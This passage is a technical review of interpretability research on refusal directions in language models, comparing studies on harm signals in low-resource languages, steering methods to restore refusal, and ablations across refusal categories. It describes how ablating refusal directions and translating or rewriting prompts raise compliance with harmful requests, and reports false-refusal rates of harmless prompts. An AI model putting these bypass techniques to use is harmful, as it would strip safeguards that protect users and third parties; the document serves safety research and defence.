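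If the harm signal contributes to refusal, languages with a stronger harm signal should also have a stronger refusal signal. Ifebi and colleagues found that correlation in Qwen (r = 0.53), but found negative correlations in Aya (−0.79) and Llama (−0.68). We wouldn't expect the negative correlations if recognizing harm simply led to refusal, with the same threshold in every language.

Minionese also contains altered translations. In one version, prompts were translated into the target language, back into English, and into the target language again, which should roughly preserve their meaning. This raised Llama's compliance from 15% to 48% in Hindi and Aya's from 14% to 51% in Korean. Almost all the prompts in this debate were machine-translated at least once, so some of the apparent effect of language may come from the translations. Writing prompts in another script also had a large effect.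 Ifebi and colleagues attribute this to a collapse of the harm signal, but their classifier and separation results are for ordinary translations, so the explanation is untested.

### Do the results conflict?

A low retained component and a high AUC are compatible, because they measure different things. The retained component gives the distance between the average harmful and harmless prompt, as a fraction of that distance in English. The AUC also depends on how widely the prompts in each group are spread. If the scores in both groups are normally distributed with the same standard deviation σ, then

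AUC = Φ(gap / (σ√2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose that the gap in English is 12 and σ is 2, which gives an AUC of almost exactly 1. The table shows the AUC in another language for three retained components and three spreads. The numbers are made up.

| Retained component | Gap | σ = 2 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 6.6 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 27% | 3.2 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
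| 10% | 1.2 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.96 |

Suppose harmless prompts score 0 on average in both English and another language, harmful English prompts average 12 with a standard deviation of 2, and the model refuses when the score exceeds 8. It then refuses about 98% of harmful English prompts. If the other language retains 10% of the gap, its harmful prompts average 1.2, and the model refuses practically none of them. The AUC in that language can still be 0.96 if the standard deviation is 0.5. If the standard deviation is 2, as in English, the AUC is only 0.66 and the harm is hard to detect from the score. Aziz and colleagues plot the spread of scores only for whole groups of languages, and Oppong and colleagues report only averages along the English direction, so neither study shows which case applies to a particular language.

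By the same measure, harmful prompts in the Indian languages retain 53% to 60% of the English component in Sarvam-30B, if the lengths and cosines come from the same layer. That is far more than in any of Oppong and colleagues' twelve pairs, so Sarvam's signal may be strong enough to detect even if the spread is unchanged.

However, a difference in spread can't reconcile the negative values with AUCs above chance. A negative component means that safe prompts score higher on average than harmful ones, which would normally put the AUC below 0.5. Both studies cover Amharic and Swahili in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Oppong and colleagues report negative values for literal prompts in three of those four language-model pairs, while Aziz and colleagues report AUCs well above chance in all four. These results conflict, and something in the study designs must explain why.

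| Study | Source of the direction or classifier | Layer | Harmless prompts | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aziz and colleagues | ten high-resource languages | 15 (Qwen), 20 (Gemma), 10 (Llama) | translated Alpaca instructions | AUC |
| Kompella and Mahajan | each language | 11 of 19 | matched twins | cosine, steering |
| Oppong and colleagues | English | 16 | unrelated text in each language | retained component |
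| Ifebi and colleagues | each language | all | matched pairs | AUC |

The choice of layer is an unlikely cause in Qwen, where the two studies used neighbouring layers, but it may matter in Llama, where they used layers 10 and 16. Pooling ten languages is not the cause. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) trained a classifier on English alone at layer 13 of Qwen2.5-7B, and it separated translated AdvBench prompts from translated Alpaca instructions with an AUC of 0.98 in Amharic and 0.99 in Swahili.

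That leaves the prompts as the most likely cause. Suppose that harmfulness raises a Swahili prompt's score along the English direction by 3 units, but the safe Swahili texts come from a source that scores 4 units higher than ordinary safe requests. The measured difference is then −1, and the harm signal seems to have vanished. Aziz and colleagues avoid this problem by translating the same harmful and harmless prompts into every language. Their design has the opposite bias, because differences in style and subject matter between AdvBench and Alpaca can raise the AUC in every language, whether or not the model represents harm.

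### Harmless prompts that look harmful

Balani and Panda tested whether these superficial differences matter by repeating their experiment with XSTest, in which harmful and harmless prompts have similar wording. They retrained the classifier on the English XSTest prompts and applied it to machine translations in nine languages. The AUCs are for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Language | AdvBench and Alpaca | XSTest |
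|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| French | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Arabic | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Hindi | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Telugu | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Swahili | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Amharic | 0.98 | 0.56 |

Aya-Expanse-8B gave nearly the same pattern, with an AUC of 0.55 for Amharic. Translation quality doesn't fully explain the drop. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese scored about the same when Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and compared the wording, but the AUC fell by 0.21 in Telugu, 0.04 in Arabic and 0.02 in Vietnamese. Some of the drop may come from how the model splits words into tokens. Qwen uses about eight tokens for each English word's worth of Telugu and about one for Mandarin. Once Balani and Panda accounted for both translation quality and tokenization, the effect of the resource tier was no longer statistically significant, although nine languages are too few to separate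 the two.

This experiment removes the best argument that the harm signal is intact in low-resource languages, since it shows that a near-perfect AUC against Alpaca prompts can coexist with near-chance performance on harder ones. It is weaker evidence that the signal is missing, because some of the loss could come from reading the signal too late in the network. Balani and Panda chose the layer that worked best in English for each set of prompts, which was layer 13 of Qwen for the easy comparison and layer 23 for the hard one. In Sarvam-30B, the late layers carry much more information about a prompt's language than the middle ones do. They also confusingly call the 200 XSTest prompts used as harmful examples "safe requests". The comparison is sound only if they kept the original labels, under which those prompts are unsafe.

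In languages that a model knows fairly well, such as Hindi in Sarvam-30B, the studies best fit the explanation that the model recognizes harm but fails to act on it. In Amharic, Qwen may not understand requests well enough to recognize harm. The AUC falls almost to chance on similar prompts, Qwen refuses harmful and harmless requests about equally often, and its written Amharic is poor. Results for Swahili fall between these cases and vary by model.

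### An experiment that could decide

Balani and Panda propose adding the English harm direction to low-resource prompts and checking whether this restores the separation between harmful and harmless ones. But adding the direction raises every prompt's projection onto it by the same amount, so the separation at that layer, as measured by AUC, can't change. The test has to measure how often the model refuses both harmful and harmless prompts.

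Native speakers would write matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests, and researchers would first check that the model can explain in its own words what each request asks for. They would then add the same amount of the English direction to every prompt, at the same layer and at every generation step. In the made-up example above, the language with a 10% retained component has average scores of 1.2 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones. Adding 7.4 raises these to 8.6 and 7.4, on either side of the threshold of 8. With a spread of 0.5, the model would refuse 88% of harmful prompts and 12% of harmless ones. With a spread of 2, it would refuse 62% and 38%. The same difference in average scores can therefore produce quite different refusal rates, depending on how much individual prompts vary.

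If the dose raised both refusal rates equally, researchers could replace each low-resource prompt's component along the English direction with the value from its English translation, to supply the information about harm that the prompt lacks. If the model then refused mainly the harmful prompts, it would still be able to act on information about harm, and the failure would be in recognizing harm in that language. If it still answered the harmful prompts, either the later layers would also be failing in that language or refusal would depend on something other than this component. Researchers could use random directions of equal length to measure how much of either effect comes from disturbing the model.

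Kompella and Mahajan's steering experiment comes closest to the first half of this test, and its results favour the explanation that the model fails to act. Nobody has run an equivalent test, with matched harmless prompts, in Amharic, Yoruba or the other languages where the two sides disagree.

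## Can an English direction restore refusal in low-resource languages?

Adding a direction to every prompt can make a model refuse harmless requests too, as Arditi and colleagues found in English. In low-resource languages, the model's activations for harmful and harmless prompts are often closer together, which makes it harder to find a strength that triggers refusal only for the harmful ones. Sarvam-30B refused few benign prompts when a direction was added, but its developers built it for the languages tested. For languages that a model handles less well, researchers have tried adding the direction only to prompts that look harmful.

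### Conditional steering

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduced a method called CAST, which uses two vectors. A behaviour vector v raises refusal, and a condition vector c separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. At a chosen layer, CAST computes the cosine between the activation h and its projection onto c, which equals

|h · c| / (‖h‖ ‖c‖)

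It adds a multiple of v only if this value falls on the harmful side of a threshold. A search over the training prompts picks the layer, the threshold and which side counts as harmful.

CAST raised the refusal rate of the chat model Hermes 2 Pro from 19.3% to 83.3% on harmful prompts, and from 1.0% to 2.4% on harmless ones. The test was easy because its prompts were in English and came from the same collections or harm categories as the training prompts.

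In *AdaSteer*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025) varied the steering strength by prompt instead of switching steering on or off. AdaSteer adds one vector towards refusal and another towards compliance. It adds more of the first the further a prompt lies from the refusal side, and more of the second the more harmless the prompt looks. On a set of multilingual attacks, it raised the share that Qwen2.5-7B resisted from 14% to 90%, and the share that Gemma 2 9B resisted from 1% to 86%. But they measured false refusals only on English prompts, so a model that refused everything in an unfamiliar language would have scored just as well.

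Adding the steering vector only to selected prompts isn't necessarily better than adding a well-chosen constant amount to every prompt. Suppose a model refuses whenever a prompt's projection s exceeds T. Adding d to every prompt's projection makes the model refuse prompts with s > T − d. If a classifier instead uses s to trigger a large addition whenever s > τ, the model refuses prompts with s > τ. These are the same prompts if d = T − τ. Conditional steering can do better only if the classifier uses more information than the projection, or if refusal depends on more than the projection, as it does in real models.

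### The few-shot classifier

Aziz and colleagues designed a classifier that uses ten numbers instead of one, and tested it in their six low-resource languages. The direction they add is the one pooled from ten high-resource languages, so it is not purely English. In ablation tests, it lowered refusal more than an English direction in Qwen and Gemma, and by a similar amount in Llama. The method works as follows:

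1. Compute a difference in means for each of the ten high-resource languages and scale each to unit length.
2. Find ten perpendicular axes that span these vectors, and describe each prompt by its ten coordinates on them.
3. Fit a logistic regression that predicts harmfulness from the coordinates, using 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts per high-resource language, plus 32 of each from the target language.
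4. Choose the threshold with the best F1 score, which balances missed harmful prompts against false alarms.
5. If a prompt scores above the threshold, add the pooled direction at one layer. Otherwise, ablate it at that layer.

The amount added is the upper quartile of harmful projections minus the lower quartile of harmless ones, both measured in the high-resource languages. It is the same for every target language, so only the classifier adapts to the language.

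Ten vectors span at most ten dimensions, so the ten axes keep everything in the original directions. Using all ten axes instead of one raised F1 only modestly, from 0.776 to 0.810, averaged over models and numbers of target-language examples.

It is unclear which examples set the threshold, because the text describes choosing it on the target-language examples, while the pseudocode uses the whole training set. The 64 target-language prompts make up less than 2% of that set. In a simpler, one-direction version, one or two target-language examples of each kind often improved the classifier. A direction computed from so few target-language examples was usually worse than the pooled direction with an adjusted threshold, which is consistent with Ivanova's finding that Bashkir and Tajik were poor sources of directions.

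### Gains and losses by model

The table shows refusal rates averaged over the six languages and three models, then selectivity for each model. "Matched data" means that Aziz and colleagues re-estimated a method from the same prompts they used for their own method, including the 64 target-language examples.

| Method | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Selectivity | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
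|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 43.9% | 9.9% | 34.0 | 15.3 | 60.1 | 26.6 |
| Classifier, high-resource data only | 54.5% | 10.1% | 44.4 | 38.6 | 75.6 | 19.0 |
| Classifier, with 64 target examples | 67.2% | 12.7% | 54.5 | 42.4 | 79.6 | 41.5 |
| CAST, matched data | 51.9% | 18.3% | 33.6 | 15.4 | 63.0 | 22.5 |
| CAST, original data | 60.3% | 29.5% | 30.9 | 19.2 | 62.9 | 10.5 |
| AdaSteer, matched data | 59.6% | 52.8% | 6.8 | 11.3 | 7.8 | 1.3 |
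| AdaSteer, original data | 60.9% | 31.5% | 29.4 | 12.0 | 48.0 | 28.1 |

The few-shot classifier reaches a selectivity of 54.5, compared with 34.0 for the unmodified models, 33.6 for CAST and 6.8 for AdaSteer. CAST therefore brings no improvement on this measure, and AdaSteer makes the models much worse. AdaSteer's low score may be due as much to re-estimating it on the matched data as to the method itself, because it reaches 29.4 with its original data. Its refusal vector contrasts harmful prompts that models refuse with harmful prompts that they answer. Models answer few harmful prompts in high-resource languages, so the matched data may have contained too few answered examples.

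In Llama, the classifier reduced refusal of harmful prompts until it had target-language examples. Refusal of harmful Khmer prompts fell from 44.8% to 25.3% with high-resource data alone, then rose to 58.2% with the 64 examples. This is probably because the method's last step ablates the direction from prompts that the classifier labels harmless. If the threshold is too high for a language, these include harmful prompts that the model would have refused on its own.

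Some languages had poor results that the averages don't show. With target-language examples, Qwen refused 87.2% of harmful Yoruba prompts, but it also refused 48.6% of harmless ones, up from 39.8%. In Amharic, it still refused only 32.2% of harmful prompts.

The remaining failures also have different causes in the two models. In Gemma, the classifier missed 93.7% of the harmful prompts that the model still answered. In Qwen, it flagged 67.8% of such prompts, but adding the direction didn't make the model refuse. A better threshold would therefore help Gemma much more than Qwen.

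The size of the improvement is uncertain for two reasons. First, Aziz and colleagues' baselines did not include a constant dose tuned for each language on the same 64 examples, so it is unclear how much the classifier adds. Second, the results depend on the judge. When they relabelled responses from Qwen in four of the languages with a different judge, Qwen3Guard, the harmless refusal rate was 12 points higher on average, while the harmful rate hardly changed.

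### Tests on MultiJail and IndoSafety

PolyRefuse is machine-translated, so Aziz and colleagues also tested the classifiers on two collections that native speakers wrote or edited. MultiJail has 315 harmful English prompts that native speakers translated into nine languages, including Swahili, Bengali and Javanese. IndoSafety covers formal and colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau, and includes harms specific to Indonesia.

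With at most one harmful and one harmless example from the target language, the best Gemma classifier had a balanced accuracy of 0.933 on MultiJail and 0.902 on IndoSafety. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on harmful and harmless prompts. Llama's classifier reached 0.765 and 0.713. Neither collection has matching harmless prompts, so the harmless half of each test came from translated Alpaca instructions. A classifier could therefore score well partly by telling the two sources apart.

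Aziz and colleagues report how well the classifiers sort prompts from both MultiJail and IndoSafety, but they steered the models and measured refusal of harmful prompts only for IndoSafety.

| Model | Unmodified | Direction added when flagged | Direction always added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.0% | 68.1% | 71.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 14.9% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.2% | 60.4% | 62.4% |

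These are large increases on prompts that differ from the training data in both subject and style. But no refusal rates are reported for harmless prompts here, so refusals of those may have increased too. Llama's classifier missed 5.5% of the harmful prompts in this experiment. If this is the classifier with a balanced accuracy of 0.713, it must have flagged about 52% of the harmless ones.

### Clamping the projection in African languages

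Faruna's method, LSR-Anchoring, uses no examples from the target language. It takes a direction from 100 harmful and 50 harmless English prompts and applies the rule

h′ = h + max(0, α − h · v̂) v̂

which raises any projection below α to exactly α. Addition preserves the gap between two prompts, but this clamp gives every prompt below α the same projection. In the worked example with two coordinates, the harmful and harmless prompts in the second language projected to 3.4 and 0.6. A clamp at 5.4 would put both at 5.4, and the model would refuse both.

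Faruna tested 100 harmful prompts per language (90 in Igala, a Nigerian language with about two million speakers) and 50 harmless ones. The table shows the change in the refusal rate on harmful prompts, in percentage points, and the share of harmless prompts that the model refused after steering.

| Language | Llama-3-8B: change | Llama-3-8B: harmless refused | Qwen2.5-7B: change | Qwen2.5-7B: harmless refused | Llama-3.1-70B: change |
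|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoruba | +81 | 100% | +35 | 24% | +100 |
| Igbo | +80 | 100% | +38 | 10% | +99 |
| Hausa | +82 | 98% | +51 | 50% | +96 |
| Igala | +81 | 100% | +49 | 6% | +100 |
| Swahili | +62 | 100% | +11 | 12% | – |
| Arabic | +21 | 96% | −10 | 0% | −20 |

Llama-3-8B refused nearly all prompts, including harmless ones, so its gains don't count as a repair. In Qwen, the clamp was selective in Igala and Igbo but not in Hausa, where the model refused 55% of harmful prompts and 50% of harmless ones. Mistral-7B had the best trade-off. In Igala, its refusal rate on harmful prompts rose by 75 percentage points, while it refused 6% of harmless prompts. The clamp tends to make the projections of harmful and harmless prompts equal, so other parts of the activation must be helping Mistral tell them apart.

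Faruna read 128 responses and found that, in the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, most of the apparent refusals expressed uncertainty about the language instead of declining the request. The gains in refusal for those models are therefore upper bounds. In the 70-billion-parameter model, 92% of the apparent refusals in Yoruba and 84% in Igala were genuine.

*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) gives another reason to read the responses. Higher refusal rates correlated with lower attack success in English (r = −0.84) and Nigerian Pidgin (r = −0.97), but the correlation was much weaker in Yoruba (r = −0.41), where models often failed to understand the prompt. The paper recommends reporting comprehension alongside refusal.

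Faruna also replaced the difference in means with a single feature from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In Llama-3-8B this gave gains of 70 points in Igbo and 62 in Igala, but only 6 in Yoruba. Faruna did not measure refusals of harmless prompts for this version. Faruna argues that they can't have collapsed because the model's output distribution changed little (a KL divergence below 1), but the paper's table lists 1.35 for Igala and 2.35 for Igbo.

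The study is a single-author preprint, and its text and tables disagree elsewhere too:

- The text describes the effect on Arabic in Llama-3-8B as negative at every strength, while the table gives a gain of 21 points.
- For four languages in Llama-3-8B, the baseline refusal rate plus the gain exceeds 100%, which is impossible. In Arabic the sum is 111%.
- The abstract puts harmless refusals in Mistral and Qwen below 8%, but the Qwen table reaches 50%.
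- The paper claims that scores on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, never fall by more than 0.35 points. Mistral's fell by 0.98, at a strength of 2, when the effective strength was 25.

A similar doubt applies to the measure of how far harmful prompts in each language lie from English ones. Faruna gives a value of 0.55 for Igala, computed from activations in Llama-3-8B. *LSR* (2026), Faruna's earlier benchmark, gives the same value for Igala, but from the behaviour of Gemini 2.5 Flash on 14 prompts. The match could be a coincidence, or the number may have been carried over from one paper to the other.

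A gain of 100 points for the largest model is possible only if it refused no harmful Yoruba prompts before steering. The red-teaming study found that the closely related Llama 3.3 70B refused none, which makes the result more plausible. But there are no figures for harmless prompts, so steering may have made the model refuse those too.

### The conflict over Arabic

Faruna concludes that English directions fail in Arabic on every architecture, because Arabic safety representations occupy a separate region of activation space. By contrast, Wang and colleagues found that adding an English direction worked across languages, and the only exception they single out is Yoruba.

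| | Wang and colleagues | Faruna |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 2 9B | Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B |
| Intervention | adds the vector | raises low projections to a minimum |
| Layer | chosen by a search, about 12 in Llama and 15 to 19 in Qwen | 12 in Llama-3-8B, 26 in Qwen |
| Arabic refusal rate before steering | 94%, 84% and 96% | 90% in Llama-3-8B, 11% in Qwen |

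Wang and colleagues' result from adding the English direction is limited evidence, because the models already refused most harmful Arabic prompts and compliance could fall by at most 16 points. Their ablation result is stronger evidence, because removing the English direction substantially raised compliance in Arabic, so Arabic refusals depend on it. In Qwen, Balani and Panda's English classifier also separated harmful Arabic prompts from similarly worded harmless ones almost perfectly.

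Faruna's own distances don't support the geometric explanation either. Yoruba is farther from English than Arabic is (0.95 versus 0.90), yet the clamp raised refusal in Yoruba.

Qwen2.5-7B is the only model in both studies, and its baseline refusal rates differ widely. It refused 84% of harmful Arabic prompts in Wang and colleagues' test, 82.5% in Aziz and colleagues', and 11% in Faruna's. The prompts differ, and Faruna also generated text with a strong penalty on repeated words, which may have distorted the responses. Faruna does not explain the automatic method used to flag refusals, which may have missed Arabic ones.

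The choice of layer may also matter. Layer 26 of Qwen2.5-7B's 28 layers is in the last fifth of the network, which Arditi et al.'s selection rule excludes. But layer choice can't explain the results in Llama-3-8B, where Faruna and Wang et al. used similar layers.

The clamp never lowers a projection, so clamping along a direction that promotes refusal in Arabic shouldn't reduce refusal. In Qwen, the reported drop is about ten prompts. The evidence favours Wang and colleagues' view that the English direction works in Arabic, and Faruna's result is better read as the failure of one setup. Running both interventions on Qwen at layers 15 and 26, with the same Arabic prompts and with Arabic speakers labelling the responses, would settle most of the disagreement.

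### What a repair costs

Few-shot calibration needs few labels; Aziz and colleagues used 64 machine-translated prompts per language. Calibration on one low-resource language carried over well to others in Gemma (an average F1 of 0.908, against 0.912 when calibrated in the same language), but much less well in Llama (0.628 against 0.804). Retraining needs more data and computation but can achieve more. *LASA*, a retraining method, reduced the average success rate of attacks on Llama-3.1-8B from 24.7% to 2.8%.

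False refusals are the larger problem, because selectivity weights harmful and harmless prompts equally, while real users send mostly harmless ones. The few-shot classifier raised refusal by 23.3 points on harmful prompts and 2.8 points on harmless ones. If one request in a thousand were harmful, the classifier would add about 23 correct refusals and 2,800 false ones per 100,000 requests. Nearly all of the added false refusals come from Qwen, whose refusal rate on harmless prompts rose from 13.5% to 20.2%, while the rates for Gemma and Llama rose by about a point or less.

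Even these rates are probably lower than they would be for harmless requests that contain alarming words, because all the harmless test prompts were ordinary Alpaca instructions, the easy case in Balani and Panda's comparison.

The effect of steering on general ability remains largely unmeasured. Aziz and colleagues found no loss on Global-MMLU, a multilingual version of MMLU, in the four languages it covers. But the unmodified models scored only 23% to 35% on its four-option questions, where guessing gives 25%, so the test could hardly have detected a loss. Faruna tested Mistral and Qwen on MMLU at lower steering strengths than those that restored refusal, and did not test the steered 70-billion-parameter model on it at all. A better test would use tasks that the unmodified model can do in the target language, such as summarising a short text, and have native speakers compare its answers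 with and without steering.

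## Does one direction cover every category of harm?

Results are more mixed when researchers change the subject of a request rather than its language. A well-chosen direction derived from some kinds of harmful request also lowers refusal of other kinds. It usually has less effect when the model declines for a reason other than harm, such as a request being too vague.

### What the usual prompts leave out

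Arditi and colleagues used collections of harmful prompts that many later studies reuse. Most of these prompts ask directly for help with a serious harm, such as hacking, fraud or violence. JailbreakBench, the usual test set, covers many of the same subjects, so a good result on it is weak evidence that a direction works for categories missing from the extraction set.

Chat models also decline requests for reasons these collections don't set out to cover. A user may leave out necessary information, ask for something the model can't do (such as transcribing a recording), or treat the model as a person, for example by asking about its childhood. Models may also decline to reveal their instructions, reproduce copyrighted text or discuss a political subject their developer has restricted.

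Whether a direction from some categories works on others is a different question from whether the categories share one direction. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the difference in means for category i is

r_i = c + u_i

where c is common to all categories and u_i is specific to one. Let all these vectors be perpendicular and of length 1, so that any two category directions have a cosine of 0.5. Suppose also that the model refuses when an activation contains enough of c.

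Adding any category's direction then supplies the full amount of c, so it can cause refusal in every category. Ablating one category's direction removes all of c from that category's prompts but only half of it from another category's, so the model may still refuse those. If researchers ablate the average of n categories' directions, a category outside the average keeps 1/(n + 1) of c, or about 9% when n is 10. Directions can therefore differ considerably and still transfer, and they may transfer better under addition than under ablation.

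### The angles between eleven categories

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Seven categories concern safety or content policy, including hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. The other four are incomplete requests, questions with no determinate answer, requests beyond the model's abilities, and requests that treat the model as human. These four come from CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model shouldn't simply carry out.

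Each direction is the difference in means between 32 prompts from the category and 32 harmless ones. Joad and colleagues call one of the seven safety directions "over-refusal", but from their description of the data it seems to contrast unsafe XSTest prompts with harmless ones, so it belongs with the harm directions. The table summarises the cosines they report for Gemma at layer 20.

| Pair of categories | Average cosine | Range |
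|---|---|---|
| Both about safety or content policy | 0.71 | 0.39 to 0.92 |
| Neither about safety or content policy | 0.64 | 0.46 to 0.80 |
| One of each | 0.42 | −0.06 to 0.72 |

Estimation error can't explain these differences. When Joad and colleagues repeatedly computed a category's direction from separate samples, the cosines between the resulting directions averaged 0.97 to 0.99. The directions for hate speech and help with crimes are nearly parallel (cosine 0.92), while the XSTest direction is almost perpendicular to the one for incomplete requests.

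Harm and other reasons for refusing may be less similar than they appear, because most of the directions use the same harmless prompts from one dataset, WildGuardMix. For nine of the categories, the prompts contrasted with these come from other datasets, so the directions also include any difference between the datasets. The WildGuardMix and XSTest directions avoid this problem because each contrasts prompts from a single dataset. Their cosine similarities with the four CoCoNot directions average 0.18, compared with 0.51 for the other five safety directions.

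### Adding the directions

Joad and colleagues added each direction while the models responded to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that the unmodified model refused half of each group. At the main steering strength in Gemma, every direction raised the refusal rate to at least 92% on harmful prompts and 93% on harmless ones. From this and similar results in the other models, they conclude that the directions act as one shared control over refusal.

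At such a high dose, though, any direction that promotes refusal would give nearly the same result, so smaller doses are more informative. At a tenth of the main dose, whichever direction the researchers added, Gemma refused 89% to 97% of harmful prompts and 20% to 29% of harmless ones. At three tenths of the main dose, refusal selectivity ranged from 16 points for the professional-advice direction to 57 points for the direction from requests that treat the model as human.

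That range isn't necessarily evidence against a shared control, because some directions may reach the same effect at a smaller dose. It would be fairer to choose doses that give equal refusal on harmful prompts and then compare refusal on harmless ones. The low-dose results also need a more reliable baseline. Without steering, both groups should have a refusal rate of 50% by design, but one set of Llama results lists 44% and 26%.

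In Qwen, adding the direction for incomplete requests barely changed how often the model refused. With the direction added, it refused 50% of harmful prompts and 47% of harmless ones.

The directions differ more clearly in the kind of refusal they produce. Joad and colleagues added each direction on 25 harmful prompts that the model already refused, and a judge model labelled the main reason given in each response. The table shows the most common label for each direction and its share.

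| Source of the added direction | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that treat the model as human | inability (100%) | harm (48%) | harm (64%) |
| Requests beyond its abilities | inability (100%) | unclear request (40%) | inability (84%) |
| Questions with no determinate answer | inability (92%) | harm (48%) | inability (80%) |
| Incomplete requests | unclear request (76%) | unclear request (60%) | no refusal (60%) |
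| Each of the seven safety categories | harm (56–100%) | harm (68–92%) | harm (96–100%) |

In Gemma, adding the direction can change the reason for a refusal without changing the decision to refuse. For example, the model may decline a harmful request because it has no body rather than because the request is harmful. The effect is less consistent in the other two models.

The wording of refusals is less useful for telling one kind of harm from another, because all seven safety directions mostly produce refusals that mention harm. Models refuse in a similar way without steering. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,200 responses from 16 recent models to requests in 14 harm categories, and most of the models justified their refusals mainly on ethical grounds.

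Joad and colleagues also tested whether the directions track the subject of the prompts or the reason for refusing. They rewrote the prompts to invite a different kind of refusal while keeping the subject, then computed new directions from them. When they rewrote harmful requests as requests beyond the model's abilities, adding the new direction increased the number of refusals citing inability from 6 to 26 out of 50. The other five rewrites changed the count by seven or fewer, and two of them moved it slightly the wrong way. The starting counts are from the unsteered model, so adding any refusal direction could have caused some of the change. A comparison with the direction from the original prompts would isolate the effect of rewriting.

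### Ablation across categories

Joad and colleagues then ablated each direction and tested the models on a pool of refused prompts from all 11 categories. In Gemma, no single-category direction removed more than about 14% of the refusals. The share varied more in Qwen, from 1% for the direction for requests beyond the model's abilities to 48% for help with crimes and 60% for CoCoNot's own safety category. The XSTest direction removed even more, although the paper gives both 74% and 92% for it.

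Joad and colleagues take the low figures as evidence that individual directions transfer poorly, but that conclusion is too strong for Gemma. The test pool included each direction's own category, yet the directions for incomplete requests and professional advice removed no refusals. If a direction doesn't work on the category it came from, its failure on other categories can't show whether it transfers.

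The best test of transfer uses a direction computed from 32 harmful and 32 harmless WildGuardMix prompts, which were chosen using the dataset's labels for whether a response was a refusal. No prompts from the four CoCoNot categories unrelated to harm were used to compute it. The table shows the share of refusals that ablating this direction removed.

| Model | Safety and content policy | Four categories unrelated to harm |
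|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 92% | 76% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 96% | 25% |
| Llama 3 8B | 65% | 53% |

Ablating a direction derived from harmful prompts therefore also removes some refusals that have nothing to do with harm. The share it removes in Gemma is uncertain. In a separate test on prompts that Gemma had originally refused, ablating a safety direction left refusal rates of 34% to 45% in the four unrelated categories, so it removed more than half of the refusals rather than a quarter. The Llama figures may be too high, because the notes on that test describe its prompts as ones that Qwen had refused, and Llama may have answered some of them even without ablation.

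The choice of prompts can matter more than the category. Gemma's direction for the WildGuardMix category came from the same dataset and number of prompts as the curated direction, but it removed 2% of all refusals in the pool, while the curated one removed 76%. With only one sample of prompts per category, this variation could easily look like a difference between categories.

Joad and colleagues also report that a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories removed 70% to 87% of refusals, which they take as evidence of a shared component. Those figures don't match the mixture they describe. In their detailed results, the Qwen figure comes from the curated WildGuardMix direction, and the Gemma and Llama figures come from the best of five samples of short questions that the model had clearly refused. Plain mixtures, with three prompts from each category, removed an average of 35%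 of refusals in Qwen, 46% in Gemma and 38% in Llama. In Qwen, the result ranged from 17% to 64% across samples.

Those mixtures still did better than most single-category directions, as expected from the made-up example. But every mixture used the harmless prompts from the curated set, so those prompts might account for some of the improvement.

### Removing refusal in one category

In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) compared two kinds of request that Gemma 2 9B refuses, harmful requests and questions about the model's own hidden instructions. They found an intervention that lowers refusal mainly in one of these categories. If all categories shared one control, removing it should lower refusal in every category at once.

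They applied a sparse autoencoder at layer 20 and, for each category, found the 250 features whose activity rose most compared with neutral questions. They then set those features to zero and measured refusal again.

| Features set to zero | Harmful requests refused | Questions about instructions refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 250 harm features | 55% | 100% |
| 250 self-reference features | 95% | 35% |

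The model still answered all the neutral questions. Setting random features to zero left refusal unchanged, but this is a weak control because only about 91 of the autoencoder's roughly 16,000 features are active at a time. A random set of 250 would include only one or two active features on average. Removing the other category's features is a better control, because both interventions removed features the model uses, yet each mainly affected its own category.

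The harm result is the more convincing of the two. A judge model counted outright refusals and evasive answers separately. Removing the self-reference features cut refusals from 65% to 40% but raised evasive answers from 35% to 50%, so the model usually still withheld the information. Both results come from tests with only 10 to 20 prompts per category.

This qualifies Joad and colleagues' account because adding a direction and removing one test different things. Their steering results suggest that signals from many categories can trigger refusal, but not that refusal in each category normally depends on the same signal. Khindkar and Povarova's results suggest that, at layer 20, refusing harmful requests and refusing questions about instructions depend on largely separate features.

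The separate features could belong to two complete refusal mechanisms, or they could be two detectors that feed one mechanism later in the network. Khindkar and Povarova favour separate mechanisms because removing self-reference features already had some effect at layer 9, whereas removing harm features had almost none there and a clear effect at layer 20. But two detectors at different depths could produce the same pattern while feeding a single mechanism.

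Their result at layer 31 fits a shared mechanism slightly better. Removing harm features there also made the model more forthcoming about its instructions, raising compliance by 0.65 points on a five-point scale (95% interval 0.05 to 1.35). The strongest harm features at that layer relate to apologies and warnings, which might appear in any refusal.

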